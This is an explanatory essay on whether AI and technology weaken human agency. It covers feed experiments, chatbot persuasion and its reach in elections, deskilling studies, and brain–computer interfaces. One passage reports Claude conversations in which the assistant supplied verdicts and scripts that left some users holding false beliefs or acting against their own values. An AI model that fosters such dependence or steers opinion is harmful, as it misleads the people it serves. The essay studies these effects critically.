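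The result depended on which feed people had been using. Among the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Among the 3,759 who started on the algorithm, switching to the chronological feed changed none of these opinions. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one.

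The asymmetry might explain why Meta's experiments found no effect. X's algorithm showed people more posts by political activists and fewer than half as many by news organisations. Some people who switched to it began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if they later turned the algorithm off. If Facebook's algorithm had already changed whom people followed, turning it off in 2020 would have been too late to show its effect. Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out another explanation, that people who choose a chronological feed differ from those who accept the default.

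Elon Musk, who owns X, may have wanted to steer its users to the right, but an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm was already favouring right-wing content long before he bought the company. A system designed to keep people on the site could produce the same tilt if conservative posts happened to attract more replies. Users would then be steered without anybody having chosen the direction, which fits gradual disempowerment better than control by an elite. The case would be harder to classify if an owner learned of the tilt and left it alone.

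### From a study to an election

An effect in an experiment applies to people who received the treatment. Its effect on a country also depends on how many people it reaches and how much of it lasts:

average shift = effect × share of people reached × share of the effect that persists.

Suppose a chatbot reaches 10% of voters and moves them by 10 points, and half of that effect lasts until polling day. The average shift across all voters is then 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 points. If only 14% lasts, the share of the AI's effect that remained in the 2026 follow-up, the average shift is 0.14 points. A campaign would therefore do best to hold its conversations in the last few weeks before the vote.

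A half-point shift would not matter in most elections, but it could in a close one. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about a quarter of a percentage point, and if 0.5% of voters switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by a full point. However, a half-point change of opinion on a policy does not mean that 0.5% of voters change sides, because most people who warm slightly to a policy will vote as they did before. The shift matters most when the vote is close, the question is new enough that people have no settled view, and only one side can do the persuading.

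A campaign would find it difficult to reach 10% of voters. In Britain it would need to hold long conversations with nearly five million people, most of whom don't want to talk to a party's chatbot. The owner of a popular assistant doesn't have this problem, because people already ask the assistant questions. If half of all voters used it, an effect of only two points could produce the same half-point shift (2 × 0.5 × 0.5). A slant that small would also be harder for users and researchers to detect. The companies with the most users may therefore be best placed to steer a country, even if a rival has a more persuasive model.

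### Mind control or monopoly

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School argues that technology companies have moved from predicting behaviour to shaping it. They collect more data than they need to run their services, use it to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions to advertisers. The most reliable way to predict an action is to cause it, so competition pushes companies to influence what people do. One of her examples is the game Pokémon Go, which sent players to real places to find virtual creatures. Businesses such as McDonald's paid to be among those places.

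Two Facebook experiments appear often in this debate. During the 2010 US elections, the company showed about 60 million people a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who said they had voted. Turnout among them was about 0.4 percentage points higher than among people who saw no reminder. In an experiment published in 2014, researchers removed some of the emotionally positive posts from people's feeds, and those people then used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote. Both effects were tiny for each person, but the reminder still produced tens or hundreds of thousands of extra votes.

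A reminder to vote can also influence an election without changing anyone's mind. *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*, which examines how such reminders affect people's intention to vote, adds that a platform can shift opinion by filtering content or putting one candidate higher in a list. An operator that reminded only one party's supporters would gain votes for that party, and outsiders might never find out. Personal data would matter a great deal because the operator would have to know whom to leave out.

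The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow shares Zuboff's alarm but thinks she has accepted the companies' claim to advertisers that they can change people's behaviour, which he sees no reason to believe. Introducing his book-length reply, *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*, on his blog Pluralistic (2020), he wrote that "mind-control rays remain implausible." According to a summary by the bookseller Red Emma's, the book argues that Facebook and Google have made money by helping people who were already interested in, say, an extremist group to find each other. Boing Boing (2020) reports his further argument that these companies control people's lives through monopoly power. If almost everyone looks things up on Google, a bad answer at the top of the page misleads millions of people without any psychological trick.

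The feed experiments mostly support Doctorow. Effects on feelings are about two degrees on a 100-degree scale, tailoring adds little, and people on X changed their opinions partly by choosing to follow activists the algorithm had shown them. However, Doctorow wrote before chatbots could shift strangers' views by 13 points in 15 minutes. That is much more than advertisements usually achieve, though it isn't mind control, particularly since only two points remain ten months later.

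The two accounts also lead to different remedies. On Zuboff's account, the law should restrict what companies may collect and do, because breaking up Google would leave several smaller companies that all manipulate people. On Doctorow's, the monopolies should be broken up, since rules on data would leave them intact. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (Schneier on Security, 2020) that both surveillance and monopoly do harm. The reach calculation gives this view some support, since a company can make up for a weak effect with a very large audience.

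### Years, rivals and exits

The longest of these feed experiments lasted six months, while many people have used the same platforms for fifteen years. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that party loyalty might also shift, but over much longer than seven weeks. Repeated conversations could add up too. Suppose, again for illustration, that a monthly conversation moves someone 10 points and that 40% of any shift survives until the next month. The total would level off at 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points just after a conversation and 7 just before the next. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first, which seems unlikely because people get bored and the model runs out of new arguments.

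Experiments also change a few people's feeds while leaving everyone else's alone. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that such experiments therefore miss how a ranking system changes what people write. If angry posts get more readers, politicians and journalists have a reason to write them, and even users of a chronological feed will see them. The effect of ranking could therefore be larger than any of these studies can measure.

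No one has tested what happens when one owner controls several channels. Musk's companies run both X and the chatbot Grok, which X users often ask to settle political arguments. Someone who reads a claim in their feed and then gets the same claim from Grok may take that as independent confirmation. Two channels with one owner could therefore be more persuasive than two with different owners, though this is a plausible guess.

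In the conversation experiments, people heard only one side, but in an election both parties could use the same model, and much of the persuasive effect might cancel out. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that the model's supplier can decide which positions it will argue for. Equal access would not help a party whose case the model refused to make. Cheap open-weight models reduce this risk because a campaign could run one itself, but the campaign would still need a way to reach voters.

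People can also leave, though feeds that hold their attention make this less likely. On X, people who switched to the algorithmic feed were five percentage points less likely to cut back their use than those who stayed on the chronological feed. But the changes Stray and colleagues made to reduce hostility increased the time people spent on X by about 20 seconds a day, so a feed does not have to be hostile to keep its users. We don't know how many people would leave if they felt steered, because researchers paid many of these participants to stay, and most people in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment noticed nothing that would have made them want to leave.

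## Whether relying on AI weakens judgement

Deference, the other half of premise 3, can happen without anybody trying to influence people. People may defer to a system just because it is quick and usually right. Many experts in the Elon surveys feared this kind of dependence.

Writers on this subject often fail to distinguish three effects of relying on AI. Suppose a radiologist reads scans with AI. She might accept a wrong answer she would have caught on her own. After some years, she might lose the ability to catch such errors. A trainee who has always worked with the software might never acquire that ability. Researchers can test whether people accept errors by giving them faulty advice. To show that people have lost a skill, researchers have to measure it before and after they start using AI. To show that learners never acquired it, researchers have to compare learners with and without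 AI.

### Accepting a wrong answer

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, use the term overreliance for human decisions that follow a model's mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested for it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

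That study had no group working without suggestions, but Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues included one in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). They gave business consultants a problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. When the tasks suited GPT-4, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more of them than those who didn't.

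Whether deference is a mistake therefore depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose that the radiologist alone is right about 85% of scans and the software is right about 95%. If she accepts every suggestion, she will also be right about 95%, which is better than relying on her own judgement. If she could catch half of the software's errors without rejecting any correct answers, she would reach 97.5%. With software that is right about 99% of scans, catching half of its errors would add only half a percentage point. As a system improves, an employer has less reason to pay for the skill of checking it, and there are fewer accidents to show that the skill has been lost.

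### Practising with the answer at hand

The evidence is strongest for skills that people never acquire. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; journal publication 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high school pupils. According to PsyPost, the trial took place in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish school in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, pupils practised material they had already covered and then took an exam without help.

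The researchers randomly varied the help that pupils had while practising. Some had only their notes and textbook. Some also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and others also had a tutor based on the same model, GPT-4, but told to give hints instead of answers. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot got practice grades 48% higher than those without AI, but exam grades 17% lower. Pupils with the tutor got practice grades 127% higher than those without AI, and about the same exam grades, the public broadcaster KQED reports.

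So the safeguard removed the harm but didn't produce any extra learning. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought the tutored pupils were far ahead. Pupils who used AI, including high achievers, were also too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, which is published by the business school where Hamsa Bastani teaches. The trial covered one school and a model from 2023. The exam came straight after the practice, so the trial doesn't show how long the disadvantage lasted.

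Adults who already had professional skills also learned less with AI. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, though InfoQ (2026) calls the group mostly junior. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and a random half had access to a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the AI group averaged 50% while the others averaged 67%, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations.

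The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical participant with the assistant, and Shen and Tamkin think people learned by resolving those errors. If they are right, AI assistance does the most harm to people's ability to find errors, which they need to supervise AI.

The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

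| How people used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Let it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

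The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%. The 12 in the last three averaged 69%, almost the same as the group without AI. Careful users apparently lost nothing and gained very little. But these groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions might have learned the most anyway.

Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping participants from using AI. In their first pilot, 35% of the group assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second pilot, the researchers gave stricter warnings, and about 25% still used it. This could be a sign of dependence, or participants may just have wanted to finish a dull task that paid a flat fee.

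Using AI may also affect how hard people try afterwards. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Two tested fractions and one tested reading comprehension. In the fraction experiments, some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with the answers. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. In the first experiment, those who had used AI solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

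That gap is probably too large, because the researchers had dropped anyone who couldn't solve at least three of the earlier problems, and people who were bad at fractions could pass this filter by asking GPT-5. The second experiment corrected this flaw. The AI group solved 71% of the problems and the comparison group 77%, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. Within the AI group, people who had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Those who reported ignoring the AI solved 89%, more than the comparison group, which again suggests that different kinds of people use AI differently.

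Fifteen minutes is too short a time for people to forget how to add fractions. The comparison group had simply practised more, and some AI users may have resented losing the help, especially as they earned nothing for correct answers. Liu and colleagues warn against taking the results as evidence about all tasks.

### Losing a skill

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether experts lose skills after working with AI. It compares more than 1,400 bowel examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before and the three months after the centres started using AI to find growths in late 2021. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to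 10.5 percentage points for the fall. If the whole fall came from doctors getting worse, they would have missed adenomas in about 60 more patients per thousand. Fortune (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised and suspected that overreliance on AI was partly to blame.

But the study was observational and had no centre without AI for comparison. The workload also grew, from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The patients may also have differed between the periods. The odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in people aged 60 or over, so a change in the mix of patients could easily shift the rate. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of detection were still about 31% lower after AI arrived, but they could not adjust for everything.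 Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who urges caution about blaming AI alone.

Lost skill is a plausible explanation for the Polish data, but it is far from established. Lost skill alone makes it hard to explain why doctors who used AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was also below the earlier rate without AI. Either the patients or the working conditions had changed, or the doctors had become less attentive with the software as well as without it. Another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, seems to point the other way, and an editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring.

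The evidence in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) is weaker still, although the study received far more attention. Fifty-four people wrote essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or neither, while an EEG recorded their brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. ChatGPT users showed weaker connections between brain regions and struggled to quote from their own essays. Only 18 people came back for the session in which the ChatGPT users had to write without it. The researchers compared many pairs of electrodes, which makes chance findings more likely, and the preprint had not passed peer review when newspapers reported it. A larger sample would not have solved the main problem, which is that people who write less of an essay naturally think less about it at the time, and an EEG doesn't measure whether their judgement is worse the following week.

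### When people ask a chatbot to decide

Many decisions that matter for agency, such as whether to leave a partner, can't be marked right or wrong. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for deference on such decisions in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from a week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Since a conversation seldom reveals what someone truly values, they mostly measured the *potential* for these distortions.

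A small Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model graded the rest on each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgements, "mild" meant that the user occasionally asked for the AI's opinion, and "severe" meant that they systematically left moral judgement to it. The researchers compared the grades with human ratings, and more than 95% were within one level. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a grade of "moderate" passes even if a human chose "severe".

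Severe potential for distorted beliefs was rare, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two kinds were rarer. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. The true rates may be higher, since people who regret following advice don't always return to report it.

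Rates also varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software, which made up about 40% of all use. In some of the severe cases, users had Claude write complete romantic messages, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others came to believe in conspiracies against them and ended relationships as a result. Most had asked for the verdicts and scripts, and few disputed them.

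Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. They also liked conversations in which they had adopted a false belief, but not those in which they had acted on advice and regretted it, which suggests that they noticed when advice backfired but not when it misled them. This matters because developers use such ratings to train models. However, when Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores replies during Claude's training, its scores neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged disempowering replies. Distortion became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether Claude, its users or their willingness to confide in it had changed.

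Two of the four researchers, including the lead, work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so the company used Claude to evaluate Claude. The company also decided what counted as severe. The other two researchers helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so they had a stake in its thesis. Outsiders can't check the results because the conversations are private, but the team published its grading instructions, which other companies could apply to their own chatbots. The findings are unflattering to Anthropic, which makes a whitewash less likely, but an independent audit would be more convincing.

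### Feeling in control

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that people can lose influence while feeling as much in charge as before, even if an AI system is truthful and does what its user intends. They reason that people's intentions depend on their surroundings, which now include AI. A system designed to satisfy people's wishes can therefore succeed by changing those wishes into ones that are easier to satisfy, often most simply by narrowing the range of things a person wants. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the person might not notice, because feeling in control is a poor guide to what someone actually controls, and people have not evolved a reliable way to detect the difference.

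Mitelut and colleagues support this with simulations in which simple artificial agents receive recommendations and learn from the results. The agents use temporal-difference learning, which in its simplest form is

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate),

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the agent learns. Here is an illustration of how luck can remove an option. Suppose that a woman rates two equally good restaurants at 10 and that α is 0.5. One bad evening, worth 4, lowers her estimate of the first restaurant to 7. An app that recommends whichever she rates higher will now send her to the second, and as long as her evenings there are decent, she will never discover that the first had merely had an off night. Every recommendation matched her wishes, and she would say that she chose freely.

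In some of the simulations, an AI system drastically changed an agent's goals even though its influence on the agent's values was 10 to 100 times weaker than other influences. Mitelut and colleagues suggest fixed limits on how far AI may influence values. But simulated agents don't get bored or take advice from friends, so the simulations show only that the mechanism is possible and don't establish whether it operates in people.

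They propose testing whether AI can predict a person's future choices. Above a certain accuracy, for instance 30%, they think it could be said to pre-empt that person's agency. This seems wrong to me, because random guessing is right half the time when there are two options, and someone whose husband always knows what she will order for breakfast is still free to order something else.

For a better test, researchers could record people's aims, randomly give some of them an AI assistant for several months, and then ask everyone how much in control they feel. To measure actual control, they could count the options people consider, check whether people notice a recommendation that conflicts with their recorded aims, and observe how they manage when the assistant is unavailable. If Mitelut and colleagues are right, felt control should hold steady while the measures of actual control decline.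 Changes in people's aims would be harder to interpret, since people also change their minds for good reasons.

The evidence is mixed on whether people notice when relying on AI harms their learning or judgement. The Turkish pupils overestimated what they had learned, and Claude's users gave high ratings to conversations that had misled them. But the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's AI group, who lost some skill, reported learning less than the other group did, and some said they had been lazy.

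### Calculators, maps and better tutors

Critics reply that people have always let tools replace some of their skills. Sharma and colleagues partly agree. They argue that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered, because losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately or act on their values. School calculators raised similar worries. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart reviewed 79 studies in 1986 and found that calculators, used alongside ordinary lessons, generally improved the average pupil's pencil-and-paper skills. In fourth grade, however, sustained use seemed to hinder these skills, perhaps because pupils were still learning the basics.

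The comparison works well for AI that does sums or finds a route, but less well for AI that judges whether a partner is abusive. A calculator is almost never wrong, and its maker has no stake in the result. To tell whether moral or political advice is any good, a person needs the judgement they have stopped exercising.

Delegation can also widen people's choices. The nurse whose lender turned her down could ask a chatbot which rules apply and have it draft an appeal she couldn't have written herself. She wouldn't learn to write appeals, but she could contest the decision and would have a better chance of getting the car. Studies that test only what people can do unaided miss this benefit.

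Much also depends on how the AI is designed. A physics tutor at Harvard that reveals one step at a time and encourages students to try first helped them learn more in less time, according to KQED. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* suggests that AI can help pupils manage their own learning if strict rules stop it from supplying answers. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), learners gained 0.56 standard deviations more from a redesigned assistant than from an ordinary one (95% interval 0.10 to 1.05). However, the developers were testing their own system, and when it was compared with an ordinary language model set up as a teacher, its advantage could have been due to chance. A newer model may not help by itself, since *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review of many studies, found no significant difference between model versions.

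These designs work only if people use them, and a pupil who dislikes hints can open an ordinary chatbot instead. Nobody knows how common that is or how much it harms learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies can see how millions of people use AI but not what they learn, while trials measure learning only on a small scale. It concludes that the evidence does not yet prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

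### Whether these harms need an elite

None of these harms requires a controlling elite. A pupil who copies answers from an open-weight model on her own laptop learns as little as one who copies them from ChatGPT. In these trials, no owner was trying to weaken anyone's judgement. The evidence therefore supports the dependence version of the argument, but by itself gives little support to the versions in which somebody takes control.

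Dividing up ownership of AI might weaken people's judgement further. If users prefer a chatbot that decides for them, a company whose chatbot leaves more decisions to them will lose customers to a less restrained rival. A cooperative owned by its users would face the same pressure, since its members would be the ones asking for answers. A dominant company could restrain its chatbot with less risk of losing customers, though it would have little reason to do so. A school system or a regulator could require safeguards without owning the AI.

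Ownership does affect what happens to people once they depend on a system. When millions rely on the same model, a single error or deliberate change reaches all of them. People who have stopped checking answers are easier to steer, and participants in the persuasion experiments were already poor at noticing false claims. People who depend on a system are also easier to overcharge. A small business whose staff can no longer write a contract without a particular assistant will probably keep paying when the price doubles.

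## Whether machines can read or direct the body and brain

Feeds and chatbots influence people through what they see and hear. The literal reading of "biological gadget" supposes a more direct route, through sensors and electrodes on or inside the body. Harari (2020), in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, puts the idea as an equation:

B × C × D = AHH.

B is biological knowledge, C is computing power, D is data, and AHH is the "ability to hack humans". He argues that somebody with enough of the first three could understand people better than they understand themselves, predict and manipulate their feelings and decisions, and eventually decide for them.

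Hacking a person in this sense requires the ability to read their inner state, predict their choices and change those choices. Having one of these abilities doesn't guarantee the others. Nobody can calculate the equation, because its terms have no units, but it implies that if one factor is close to zero, so is the product. For almost everyone, the factor close to zero is data from inside the brain, because nobody is recording it.

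### Decoding attempted speech and movement

The best readings come from implanted brain–computer interfaces (BCIs), which translate brain activity into text, speech or cursor movements. A surgeon places tiny electrodes in the area that controls the mouth or hands. When a paralysed person tries to speak, neurons in that area fire in different patterns for different sounds, even if the muscles barely respond. Software estimates which sound the person is attempting, and a language model assembles the sounds into likely words.

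In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Over nearly two years, he used a 256-electrode implant at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences. Nature Asia's *Neuroscience* (2026) summarises a trial by Justin Jude and colleagues in which two paralysed people attempted the finger movements of typing. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested sentences that people only imagined saying.

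| What participants did | People | Speed | Errors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to say sentences shown on a screen | 1 | 30 to 50 words a minute | As low as 0.8% of words | Card and colleagues |
| Tried to say their own sentences at home | 1 | 56 words a minute | 47% of sentences not fully right at first | Card and colleagues |
| Tried to type | 2 | 110 and 47 characters a minute | 1.6% of words for the faster typist | Nature Asia |
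| Imagined sentences from a 50-word vocabulary | 3 | Not given | 14% to 33% of words | Kunz and colleagues |
| Imagined sentences from a 125,000-word vocabulary | 2 | Not given | 26% to 54% of words | Kunz and colleagues |

Natural conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. The man with ALS had previously managed six or seven words a minute, using interpreters or a head-operated mouse.

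Copying sentences from a screen is easier than conversation. When he copied sentences by mouthing them silently, the method he came to prefer, the system got 96.5% of the words right. If errors fell at random, about 68% of eleven-word sentences would be perfect at that accuracy (0.965 to the eleventh power). In his own conversations, where sentences averaged about eleven words, only 53% were perfect. He corrected another 13% on screen and rated 26% as mostly right.

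These results depend on the user's effort. The man rated his sentences, and the software used the correct ones as training examples. Jude's typing system needed only 30 practice sentences. But *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* reports that the faster typist started at 30 to 40 characters a minute and reached 110 through practice, while the decoder's accuracy stayed about the same.

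The groups are also tiny, and the man with ALS took part in the inner speech study too. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, warns that small, overlapping groups and incomplete follow-up make it hard to compare the safety of different implants.

An implant can pick up some thoughts that its user never meant to share. Kunz and colleagues found that inner speech produces a weaker version of the brain activity produced by attempted speech, so a decoder trained only on attempted speech could recognise some inner speech. When two participants counted coloured shapes without being told to count in words, the software detected rising numbers. But when participants thought freely about something like a favourite film quotation, it produced mostly gibberish.

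Kunz and colleagues also tested a lock that a participant opened by imagining a keyword. The system was right 98.75% of the time about whether she had imagined it. The lock protects her privacy only as long as whoever maintains the software leaves it in place.

### Reading without surgery

Few healthy people would agree to brain surgery, so reading the brains of whole populations would require sensors outside the skull, where signals are weak and blurred. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 35 volunteers typing sentences they had just memorised. Meta's software got 32% of characters wrong with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. It got 67% wrong with scalp electrodes (EEG), and that output rarely made sense. Wrong letters tended to be close to the right ones on the keyboard, which suggests that the software was mainly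 decoding finger movements. Consumer headsets also use EEG, usually with far fewer electrodes than laboratory equipment.

Meta trained a newer version on 10 hours of MEG recordings from each of nine people, and it still got 39% of words wrong, according to *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) points out that the system needs a room-sized scanner, can't work in real time and was trained on typing, which its intended users can't do. Accuracy is lower for speech that people hear. In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026), a decoder that was given the exact time a listener perceived each word identified 22.3% of the words.

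A person's cooperation also matters in decoding language from brain scans. In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues used an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain, to reconstruct the gist of stories that three people were hearing. Each had already spent about 16 hours in the scanner to train the decoder. It did little better than chance on anyone else, and participants could defeat it by silently telling themselves a different story. Two years later, Tang and Alexander Huth cut the training to about an hour.

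The need to train a decoder on each person may turn out to be temporary. Meta researchers reported in 2025 that a wristband could use electrical activity in the muscles to recognise handwriting gestures at about 21 words a minute, even from people it had never recorded before. According to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*, Neuralink, the implant company Elon Musk co-founded, has moved a decoder from one participant to another while keeping 99% of it unchanged.

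Even these systems detect movements that a person makes or attempts. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that sustained communication depends on calibration, feedback and user control as well as accuracy. A person could refuse to help with any of these, though a brutal regime could punish the refusal.

### Emotions in faces and heartbeats

Harari's own example involves measuring emotion rather than decoding sentences. In Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, he suggests that sensors could score a person's anger at 6.8 out of 10, much as a doctor diagnoses flu. But a laboratory can confirm flu by finding the virus, and nobody has found an equivalent marker for anger.

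*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of research on faces by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, found that people often don't scowl when angry and often scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating. In 2018, Erika Siegel and colleagues combined 202 studies of heart rate, sweating and other bodily responses and found no consistent signature for each emotion.

Alan Cowen and colleagues defended a more moderate view in 2021. They used software to analyse six million videos from 144 countries and found that particular expressions tend to occur in similar situations around the world, so a face gives some information about what is going on. But nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt, and the software had learned to label expressions from the judgements of English-speaking raters in India.

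This is a problem for the North Korean bracelet that Harari imagines. To learn what anger looks like in the body, software needs examples from people who admit to being angry, and North Koreans would have strong reasons to lie. Even a fairly accurate bracelet would make many mistakes. Suppose that 1% of listeners are angry at a speech and the bracelet classifies 90% of both groups, angry and calm, correctly. Among 1,000 listeners, it would flag nine of the ten angry ones and 99 of the 990 calm ones, so 11 out of 12 people sent to the camps because of it would have felt no anger. A dictator might not mind these errors, because people who believe that the bracelet works will try to suppress their anger even if it doesn't.

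### Predicting a choice

Brain activity can help predict simple choices. In 2008 Chun Siong Soon and colleagues used fMRI to predict which of two buttons people would press, several seconds before they were aware of deciding. The predictions were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

People can also change their minds. Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) had participants play against a computer that used EEG to detect when they were about to press a pedal. Participants could still cancel the movement until about a fifth of a second before it began. Predicting whom somebody will marry or vote for is a much bigger task, and a shop can probably predict what a customer will buy better from past purchases than from a brain scan.

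### What stimulation can change

Deep brain stimulation is the most established way to alter brain activity with an implant. Surgeons insert electrodes deep in the brain and connect them to a pulse generator, usually in the chest. Günther Deuschl and colleagues tested it in 156 patients with Parkinson's disease in a trial published in 2006. In patients off their medication, stimulation reduced the severity of movement symptoms by about 41%. Serious complications were more common with stimulation than with drugs alone (13% against 4%), and one patient died of a brain haemorrhage.

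Stimulation can also affect mood, though doctors have trouble doing this on purpose. In 1999 a French team described a 65-year-old woman who began to cry and said she no longer wished to live, seconds after they switched on an electrode slightly below the intended spot. Her despair disappeared within about 90 seconds after they switched it off. Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues later tried to relieve severe depression in 90 patients. Of those who received stimulation for six months, 20% responded, compared with 17% of those whose electrodes stayed off. More patients improved over the next two years, but by then everyone was receiving stimulation, so there was no comparison group.

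Patients give conflicting accounts of what deep brain stimulation (DBS) does to their agency. Michael Schüpbach and colleagues (2006) interviewed 29 people after Parkinson's surgery, and some said they felt like a robot or "an electronic doll", even though they could move better. Sanneke de Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had received DBS for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and several felt more like themselves because compulsions no longer took up their days.

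Brain stimulation let a Dutch patient move but made him manic. Without it he was in his right mind but bedridden, so he had to choose between two kinds of agency. His doctors asked him to decide while the stimulation was off, and he chose to turn it back on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

None of this comes close to making somebody carry out an action that someone else has chosen. The nearest anyone has come may be an experiment by Michel Desmurget and colleagues (2009) on seven patients during brain surgery. Stimulating one region made patients move without realising it. Stimulating another gave them an urge to move a hand or to speak, but they didn't move. An urge to move a hand doesn't determine what the person will do with it, however. A decision to obey an order or vote for a candidate draws on memories and beliefs that involve vast numbers of cells, arranged differently in each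 person. A DBS electrode affects all the cells around it at once, and nobody knows which cells would need to be stimulated to produce such a decision, or in what pattern.

In 2002, Sanjiv Talwar and colleagues steered rats through obstacle courses. They stimulated the brain area for the whiskers as a signal to turn, then a reward area when the rat obeyed. This is more like training a dog with treats than driving a car, and it required surgery on each rat. Yang and colleagues, several of whom work for a company called Uploading Inc., forecast an eventual "bidirectional cognitive exchange" between people and machines.

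### Who controls an implant

A company can greatly affect a patient's life without controlling their thoughts. Clinicians usually choose a brain stimulator's settings, patients can adjust it within limits, and the manufacturer supplies the parts and software. Control of the data varies. Card's participant could switch on a privacy mode that stopped the researchers from recording him. Neuralink, which had 21 participants in January 2026 according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, has used more than 50,000 hours of participants' recordings to improve its decoders.

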